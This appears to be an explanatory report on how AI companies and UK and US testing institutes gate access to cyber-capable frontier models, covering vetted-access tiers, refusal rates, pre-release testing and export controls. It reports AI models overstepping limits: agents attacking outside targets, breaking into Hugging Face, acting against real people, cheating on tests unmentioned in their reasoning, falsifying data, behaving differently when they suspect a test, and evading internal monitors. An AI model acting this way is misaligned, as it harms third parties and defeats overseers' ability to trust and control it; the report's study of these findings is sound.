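Red Team Access seems to remove the filters completely for this type of task. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives a success rate of 67.6% for the model with no safeguards and 68% for Red Team users. (Fifty attempts cannot produce a rate of 67.6%, so the first figure presumably comes from a different number of runs.) The Specialized tier's extra permissions made no difference, most likely because the benchmark does not include the targets, such as power grids, that Red Team users still can't attack.

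Anthropic wanted Defense Access to score low on this benchmark, which measures attacks that the tier's members have no permission to carry out. The four successes therefore do not show that the tier is nearly useless. A test of how well members could analyze malicious software would better measure its value to them. It is also unclear how well the filters would stop a determined intruder, since nothing in the published results indicates that anyone tried to disguise the requests.

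### What the partners found

After a month, Anthropic reported that the first partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

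Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity.

The partners reported these numbers themselves, in a survey that only some of them answered. ETV Bharat says that the data came from 33 reports and that organizations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic expects the real impact to be at least five times greater. There are about 200 members, so the total would be roughly that large if the rest found flaws at nearly the same rate as the 33. Their rate may have been lower, because the organizations that used the model most were probably the most likely to have results to report.

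Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* counts more than 9,300 patches released so far, about 7% of the vulnerabilities found. The true share is probably higher, since fewer than half of the reports included patch counts. Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, seem to have had the most trouble. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that their maintainers had fixed only 97 of the 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed to them.

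Two days after it announced the 129,000 figure, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" and began offering open-source projects free, regular scans with its strongest models. Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks the program prevented, and one would be very hard to make.

### Whom to protect first

Anthropic's case for choosing partners is that other developers will soon have models like Mythos, so defenders should find and repair as many flaws as they can before attackers get the same capabilities. In June it expected this to take six to twelve months, and warned that some developers might release their models without safeguards against misuse. The Hacker News quotes the company as saying that Glasswing gives the most important defenders "an asymmetric advantage".

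This is a strong argument against releasing the model to everyone at once, which would have helped attackers as much as defenders. It is also a fair argument for starting with organizations such as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, because their software fixes also protect people who have never heard of Glasswing. CyberScoop reported in May that, in Anthropic's view, no company had yet built safeguards good enough for a public release. When Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, in June, its filters were so broad that they blocked some legitimate security work.

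The argument is weaker as a defense of how Anthropic chose its partners. Axios described AI companies as cybersecurity's new kingmakers, since they now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early access to Mythos could help them against competitors who didn't have it. JPMorganChase had access from the first day, but the Indian payment companies did not. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the choice, because the large companies it favored are potentially large customers. None of this shows that Anthropic chose for the wrong reasons, but it kept most of the membership private and did not publish its method for estimating harm, so outsiders can't check whether it applied its own criterion consistently.

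A related worry was that members might learn of a danger and be unable to tell anyone else. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote in a letter quoted by Tech Brew that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic had planned from the start to share what it learned with the wider industry. It was also due to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, on weaknesses Mythos had found in that system. Sharing these findings could help a bank outside the program, though less than letting it run the model on its own code.

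OpenAI had been vetting individual researchers as well as organizations, a broader approach than Glasswing's, and Anthropic moved in the same direction in October. Organizations can now apply for Defense Access without an invitation and read the requirements beforehand, which answers much of the original objection for ordinary security work. Anthropic still makes the decision. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, but the published rules include no appeal to anyone outside the company. The US government also takes part in decisions at the top tier. A French firm that tests power grids, for example, would need to pass a review in which the published rules give the French government no role.

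## Verified security professionals and OpenAI's cyber programs

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which let security professionals apply for looser restrictions. The launch coincided with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's strongest model for security work at the time, and came two months before Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners it had picked. The program started as an identity check and by the autumn had grown into Daybreak, which has two tiers and its own specially trained models.

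### From an ID check to a separate model

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to repair the software or someone who wants to attack it. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse plainly malicious requests and used classifiers to detect suspicious activity, but it acknowledged that such restrictions had also obstructed legitimate work. It decided to consider who was making a request as well as its content.

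In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, Willison (2026) explains that users proved their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. In return, the model interrupted their security work less often. From the start, researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only route. The program prohibited participants from using the models to steal data, create malicious software or test systems without permission.

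On 14 April, a week after Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the program was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) reports that the model could examine compiled software, the form in which most programs reach their users, for malware and weaknesses. Individuals applied through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff, according to TestingCatalog (2026), but the most permissive tier went first to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. US government agencies could not use GPT-5.4-Cyber at launch, although OpenAI was discussing access with them, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber,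 Expands Trusted Access Program*.

OpenAI changed the model weights, which let it weaken refusals that no account setting could lift, whereas Anthropic serves Fable and Mythos from the same weights.

OpenAI released the next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 7 May as a limited preview for people who defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary customers had GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified members of Trusted Access could use the same model to sort vulnerabilities by urgency, analyze malicious software and confirm that patches worked. Those in the preview could also use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorized red teaming and penetration testing.

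OpenAI illustrated the difference with two requests. The first was for a working demonstration of a published flaw, which a security team might use to check its fix. The ordinary version refused, and the Trusted Access version complied. The second was to try the demonstration on a live system. The Trusted Access version refused, and GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead. The second request, as OpenAI published it, named a target but did not mention whether the user had permission to test it. A model can't tell from an address whether the user has permission, so at this level a lot depends on vetting users beforehand.

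OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, not to be much better at security. It expected most defenders to do well enough with the general model. It released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June, along with new tools for repairing software, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026).

### Checking many people instead of choosing a few

About three weeks after Glasswing opened, OpenAI published an action plan for cybersecurity that rejected both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest capabilities to "a small number of selected organizations". OpenAI argued that national resilience depends on a wide range of defenders, including government agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), it described the principle as broad access that grows with trust, validation and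 safeguards.

An identity check is appealing because it is objective. A freelance researcher either has a valid ID or doesn't, so the company doesn't have to judge whether her work matters more than someone else's. Unlike Glasswing's criterion, an ID check doesn't favor large companies, and it costs little enough to run on thousands of people.

An ID check establishes who somebody is, but not what they intend or whether a system's owner has agreed to a test. Its main value is probably making misuse traceable. OpenAI combines it with monitoring, restrictions on approved uses and legal attestations, so a consultant who breaks the rules could lose her access and her reputation. Those penalties would be much less of a deterrent to a foreign intelligence service that can supply a real person with real documents.

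Verified accounts are also worth stealing, because the thief gets their permissions. OpenAI has therefore tightened account security. From 1 June, individuals using its most permissive models had to turn on stronger login protection against phishing, which tricks people into giving up their credentials. From 1 September, every individual Daybreak account needed a hardware security key, a small physical device required to log in.

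### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI reorganized the program on 10 August. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers, both open to approved individuals and organizations. Daybreak Blue, which the company recommends to most defenders, provides GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading general-purpose model, without the filters that normally screen security requests. Members use it to find vulnerabilities, review code, analyze malware and respond to attacks. Daybreak Red provides a specially trained model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to teams whose authorized work includes advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or red teaming. OpenAI vets applicants itself, separately from the US government's approval of GPT-5.6 customers.

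OpenAI measured how often each version would respond to a set of advanced requests, such as developing exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol with its ordinary safeguards completed 1.5% of them, and the Blue version completed 2.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

Switching off the filters therefore made almost no difference to these requests. Blue members still meet the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model, and only a differently trained model avoids them. As with Anthropic's test of Defense Access, the tier isn't meant to serve the requests tested, so a malware analyst might still find Blue a great improvement despite the 2% result. The test also counted responses without measuring their quality.

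GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. Sol did better on a different test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributed this to the specialized model's shorter, less detailed reports. So Sol, the general model, may be the better tool for some defenders even if they can get both.

### Who got GPT-6 Cyber

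GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. When Astra came out on 3 September, a limited set of Daybreak organizations got it first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers within days. Early access was therefore a small advantage. Permission to use Astra's strongest security capabilities, which OpenAI reserved for a small group of trusted testers, was a longer-lasting one.

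On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for vulnerability research. Only "select" Red customers could use it at first, although all Red customers had already passed OpenAI's checks. The company planned to admit the rest over the following weeks, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI does not appear to have explained how it chose the first group.

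OpenAI had apparently released GPT-5.6-Cyber the same way. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that OpenAI made the older model available to every Red customer only on 5 November, 87 days after presenting it as part of the tier. In its top tier, OpenAI's approach is closer to Glasswing than its principles suggest, because it checks thousands of people but still picks the first few users of each new specialized model.

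ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) quotes OpenAI's list of companies already using the model: Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Calif and Cisco. OpenAI reported that the model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI agent can turn known flaws into working exploits in a controlled environment. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored 32.1%. Without special safety instructions, the new model went outside its limits in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

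All of these numbers come from OpenAI, and independent verification is limited. Mozilla rated 81 new Firefox vulnerabilities found by the model as high severity, which gives some outside support to the claims about real software.

For defenders outside the program, GPT-6 Astra's refusals are a bigger obstacle than its weaker performance. Ordinary Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, only about six points behind GPT-6 Cyber, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most security tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". On another test, RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra refused all of them even with Daybreak Blue. An unverified customer would presumably do no better.

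So a defender outside Red has a model with most of the skill for exploit work but almost no permission to use it. Defenders who mainly review code or install patches lose less, though none of these tests measures how much.

Defenders also need money. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to search the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It developed working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. Few hospitals or town councils could pay for a search on that scale. OpenAI says it does such work on open-source software for free, which also benefits people who can't use the model.

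OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access over six months for organizations that want to run the models themselves. The intended recipients include state and local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits, and OpenAI also plans to extend the subsidies to partner countries. After attacks on American water systems, it had already offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help.

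### The complaint about Daybreak Blue

The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers, whom it does not name, told TechCrunch that the limits on Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Bianco (2026) made a similar complaint in *The safety penalty*, a post for Talos, the threat research group at Cisco, which works closely with OpenAI. He argued that restrictions on frontier models hamper security teams while they are responding to an attack, and urged organizations to work toward "operational sovereignty" so that their defensive AI can keep up with adversaries who have no such constraints.

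The complaint is strongest for people who have to prove that a flaw is dangerous. Blue refuses nearly all requests of the kind OpenAI tested in August, while an attacker's altered open-weight model refuses little or nothing. But open-weight models lag behind the frontier, so which model is more useful depends on the task and on the size of the lag. For finding and repairing flaws, which Blue permits, the defender probably still has the advantage.

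A company under attack can't wait while a developer reviews its application, so the Blue tier only helps organizations that join before an emergency. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who called the two tiers "a good first step". He thought Blue would fix the gap that left Hugging Face's staff without frontier models while they responded to July's attack, in which OpenAI's own AI agents broke into their systems.

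OpenAI does not seem to have answered the complaint about Blue directly. It came closest in its August announcement, where it conceded that its filters could block legitimate defensive work and presented GPT-5.6-Cyber partly as a response to researchers who had met persistent refusals with the previous model. It advises anyone who needs more than Blue to apply for Red. That is reasonable if Red admits qualified people quickly, but OpenAI set no target in that announcement for how quickly it would decide, whereas Anthropic publishes one for each of its two lower tiers.

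Loosening Blue's limits would also add risk. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced refusals on security tasks. OpenAI warns that reduced safeguards bring risks from the model's own behavior as well as from misuse. If every Blue member had Red's permissions, either could happen in many more places, and customers may watch their agents less closely than OpenAI does.

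### Google's Fairwind Program

Google relies more on timing. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and gave a select group of cybersecurity experts access that week. It planned to add others through its Fairwind Program, which has 650 partners, including Accenture, CrowdStrike, Snowflake and Wiz, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. The partners work with Google on cyber defense and on how it deploys its models. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the company would roll Carbon out gradually, as it had with Gemini 4 Argon, and that wider availability would follow soon.

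The wait for Gemini 4 Carbon lasted about a month at most. In November, Google's *See what 5 builders are making with Gemini 4 Carbon* listed developers on the paid API tier, AI Ultra subscribers and business customers as now having access. By Google's figures, the model scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, higher than the model OpenAI had just restricted to a few vetted companies.

Google ran its security tests without Carbon's usual safeguards, as Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* points out, so the score indicates what the model can do, not what a subscriber can get from it. OpenAI used its own implementation of ExploitGym in August, so the two companies' scores may not be strictly comparable. It would be more useful to know how much of the test Carbon completes with its safeguards on.

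It is also unclear whether Fairwind partners keep looser safeguards after the public release. If they don't, their advantage ends within weeks, while the difference between Daybreak Red and an ordinary ChatGPT account has no end date. It is unclear how Google picks its partners, or whether an independent researcher could become one.

Some companies get early access from more than one developer. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners of Glasswing and early users of GPT-6 Cyber, and CrowdStrike belongs to both Glasswing and Fairwind. These companies can compare rival developers' newest models before many smaller competitors can use any of them.

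## Government safety institutes and testing before release

Government testers get a model to find out what it does, rather than to use it as members of Glasswing and Daybreak do. For a short time, they may work with fewer restrictions than any paying customer. The two main testing bodies are AISI in the UK and CAISI, which belongs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both look for dangers to national security, such as help with hacking, and AISI also tests whether models overstep their instructions.

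### What a tester receives

Test results depend heavily on what the developer supplies. To learn what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its filters, for example, a tester needs a version without them.

The US and UK governments can both test models with weakened or disabled safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* says AISI can switch off developers' cybersecurity classifiers because it is "a trusted testing partner". AISI also gave models open access to the internet in its hacking tests. It chose these conditions to measure the most a model could do. The configurations of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that it tested in July 2026 were not for sale.

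It is unclear how often either government also gets a helpful-only model, which would lack the trained refusals as well.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a fairly full account of what different outsiders received before the model's release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, got the most permissive version.

| Tester | Subject of the tests | What it received |
|---|---|---|
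| UK AISI | Unauthorized hacking, sabotage of safety research | Astra with its raw reasoning visible |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | A near-final version for three days, with reasoning visible for two |
| SecureBio | Biology | Pre-release and helpful-only versions without classifiers, plus two versions with safeguards |
| Irregular | Hacking | Astra, which it ran in sandboxes without public internet access |
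| Four private red-teaming firms | Ways around the safeguards | A testing API that showed which stage had blocked a request |

Among these testers, OpenAI gives the testing time in days only for Apollo. AISI also doesn't say how long it had to test Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff first used that model six weeks before most partners did, so AISI probably had at most six weeks for its first test.

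AISI and Apollo could both read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI does not show outside users the raw version. Reading it helps a tester distinguish a mistake from a deliberate breach. In some of AISI's tests, the reasoning showed that Astra had recognized that the replies it was getting were automated and had gone ahead without a person's approval.

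But written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, so Astra has much more control over what a reader sees. In July, AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating on tests had tried to cheat, often without mentioning this in its reasoning. To look beyond the written reasoning, testers would have to examine the model's internal activations, and it is unclear whether any outsider has done this with Astra or Mythos.

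### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The main test was to take over a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which requires 32 steps and which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles that no model could complete before April 2025.

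AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At Anthropic's list price, that would cost at least $2,500 before any discount. Few individuals could therefore have afforded to repeat the ten attempts, even with access to the model. The model's results were still improving near the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems once it had access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

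In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that includes industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had been unable to finish Cooling Tower. With only ten attempts, chance could explain the increase from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

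AISI received the newer version after publishing its April results. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic rolled out this same version to its partners. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* likewise distinguishes an early version from a much stronger one that Glasswing members received in April. So it seems that the partners were using a stronger model than the one AISI had examined before the launch, and that AISI received the stronger model only some weeks later.

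AISI accurately called its April work pre-deployment testing, but the work could not establish what the partners' version was capable of. AISI pointed out that later versions of a model can change its estimates without any new release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, AISI researchers Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed case. They called one of the models "Claude Opus 4.5 Preview" to distinguish the pre-release snapshot they tested from the released version.

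Giving testers the final version would solve this problem but leave them less time before the launch. A developer could supply an early version for the long tests and the final one for a shorter check, and hold the release until the check was done. The voluntary arrangements don't seem to require this.

AISI is also running out of difficult tests. Its shorter hacking tasks take human experts up to 12 hours, based on known or estimated times. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI can no longer use these tasks to tell how much more the model can do, and it is building harder simulations with active defenders.

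### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested how well Mythos could attack when told to. For Astra, it also tested whether the model would attack someone it had not been told to attack. Other AI models had recently done this to real open-source projects, so AISI built a simulation of a difficult security exercise. In the simulation, internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. Astra could not reach any real systems, because other language models simulated the responses to its actions.

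Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when AISI changed them to rule out internet access more explicitly. The clearer instructions prevented nearly all of these actions, but people who set tasks for AI agents often don't state such limits.

Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has identified the target as fake, the 12% figure is much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. AISI still took the result seriously because other developers' models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before overstepping. Astra could make the same mistake. AISI was running further experiments on this when OpenAI published the system card.

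In the same system card, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. AISI reported on 28 September that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models, according to the summary on AISI's blog. The tests were different, so both findings can be true. One of OpenAI's tests presented Astra with an unauthorized target, which it left alone. AISI found a weakness in a situation that OpenAI had not tested, which is the strongest argument for outside testing in any of these cases.

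OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 25 days before AISI's fuller account came out and while the follow-up experiments were still running. The system card included AISI's main findings, so customers could read them on the first day. It is not public whether AISI advised for or against the release, or whether OpenAI changed anything because of the findings.

### METR and Apollo Research

Private testers also work by invitation, and their terms vary by release. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, while Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, had three days with Astra. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol.

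Apollo declined to treat this apparently dramatic improvement as real. In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting Apollo reported, and 50.6% at the highest, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be undergoing a test. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model either way, given how often it suspected a test and how little time Apollo had.

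Apollo could read Astra's reasoning but not that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before it. It therefore compared Astra's suspicion with that of GPT-5.5, an older model, although a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol would have been the most useful.

These organizations seem to have had a narrower task or less time than AISI, although it is hard to tell whether they had less time because AISI's terms are undisclosed. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret knowledge, about weapons for example, to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous. METR and Apollo presumably lack this resource. Private testers can also examine governments. After the July incident, in which agents in one of AISI's hacking tests acted against real people and organizations, AISI planned to have METR carry out an independent review.

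AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its November release, according to Help Net Security, which does not give the terms of the testing.

### Agreements without a veto

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, began testing models before release in the months before February 2024. That April, it signed an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share research findings and model access. The American body, which later became CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

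In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that companies had not yet released. AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft the same day, and had extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

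Meta does not appear in NIST's announcement or among the partnerships on AISI's blog, though either body could have an unannounced arrangement with it. The institutes do not need a developer's cooperation to test a model that anyone can download. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

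AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and NIST lists voluntary product improvements among the purposes of CAISI's agreements. Neither body appears able to stop a release, so a company could presumably ignore a bad result or decline to supply its next model. The US government can still control access by other means, as it did when it approved which customers could have GPT-5.6.

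A weakness of voluntary testing is that testers depend on the companies they judge. An institute that published embarrassing results might get less time or a less capable version next time. AISI's September report on Astra suggests that it was willing to take this risk. But outsiders can't see what an institute has agreed to leave out, and CAISI has completed many evaluations that the public knows about only as part of a total count.

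The arrangement also benefits companies, which helps explain why they keep agreeing to it. They get expert testing and can cite a government's involvement when they launch a product. Companies currently switch off filters and expose their models' reasoning for AISI, but if a law forced them to submit every model, they might supply only what it required. A law could also require this deeper access, if legislators knew enough to ask for it.

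### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. As of early December, it is unclear whether evaluators have started work at either company, or on what terms.

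Embedded evaluators could address problems with models used inside the company, which testing before release can't. OpenAI's long-horizon model got around its restrictions while employees were using it, when an outside tester working towards a launch would have had little reason to be there. An embedded evaluator could ask which models staff are using now and check the answer against the company's records. AISI already does a little of this work. Its staff have been attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally, to see what gets past them.

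How useful the pledges are will depend on details such as who selects and pays the evaluators, whether the company can remove them, and whom they may tell about their findings. An evaluator who finds something alarming but has promised to report only to the company's management adds little to what the company's own safety staff could do. If evaluators can go to the government or publish, the company loses some control over its secrets and may respond by limiting which teams they can visit.

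### What early knowledge is good for

Testers learn what a model can do before most of the people it will affect do, which can give a government months to prepare. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The account it published in May describes the February figure as internal, so British officials may have known about the acceleration around three months before the public did.

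AISI uses its measurements to help governments prepare. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. The NCSC publishes advice for businesses. In the US, evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through its TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that NIST's announcement does not name.

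So test findings reach security agencies, at least in general terms. It is much less clear whether the agencies get full transcripts, which could show how to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities. AISI and NIST also don't explain what happens if a model finds an unknown flaw in real software during a test. Irregular, a private tester, is reporting the flaws that Astra found in its tests to the people who can fix them, but a government might prefer to keep such flaws for its own spies. Tests on simulated networks rarely raise this question, but AISI plans to track how well AI finds flaws in real systems.

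If testers used a model for operations of their own, the developer could normally cut them off, because they reach the model through the developer's systems and do not hold the weights. But testers do have permissions that an attacker would want. The July incident showed that AISI's setup could reach real targets even when nobody intended it to. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, and the institute's general security monitoring caught the activity.

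AISI found no resulting harm. It now requires a justification before a test gets internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. These changes would also make it harder for an employee to misuse a model while claiming to test it.

An intelligence agency that wanted a frontier model for its operations would have little reason to borrow a testing institute's access, because it can sign a contract with the developer. But an institute could give it early, detailed information that a contract might not provide about which models are worth having and what they can do with their safeguards off.

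## The US government as gatekeeper for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5

CAISI tests models but can't stop a company from releasing them. In June 2026, other parts of the US government twice decided who could use a frontier model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all customers. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners while others waited.

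### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic had released the two models on Tuesday 9 June, Fable to the public and Mythos to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21pm that Friday, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to the central passage, quoted in a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026), Anthropic needed an individual license until further notice to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

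The letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Older Claude models stayed available. Some of Anthropic's own employees also temporarily lost access because of their nationality. Two weeks later, *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported that some were still barred from the company's best models.

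Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The source was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit one.

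Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the government suspended Fable over something that attackers could already do without it. Anthropic had the most to gain from this comparison, but it named the models, so the government could have checked the claim. The government does not appear to have published a rebuttal.

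Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a group of trusted organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, Tech Policy Press reported. The group included roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Quartz (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned on 1 July, nearly 19 days after the letter arrived.

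Fable 5 returned from its suspension with tighter filters. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

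Export controls usually apply to goods, software or technical knowledge that pass to foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a license. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

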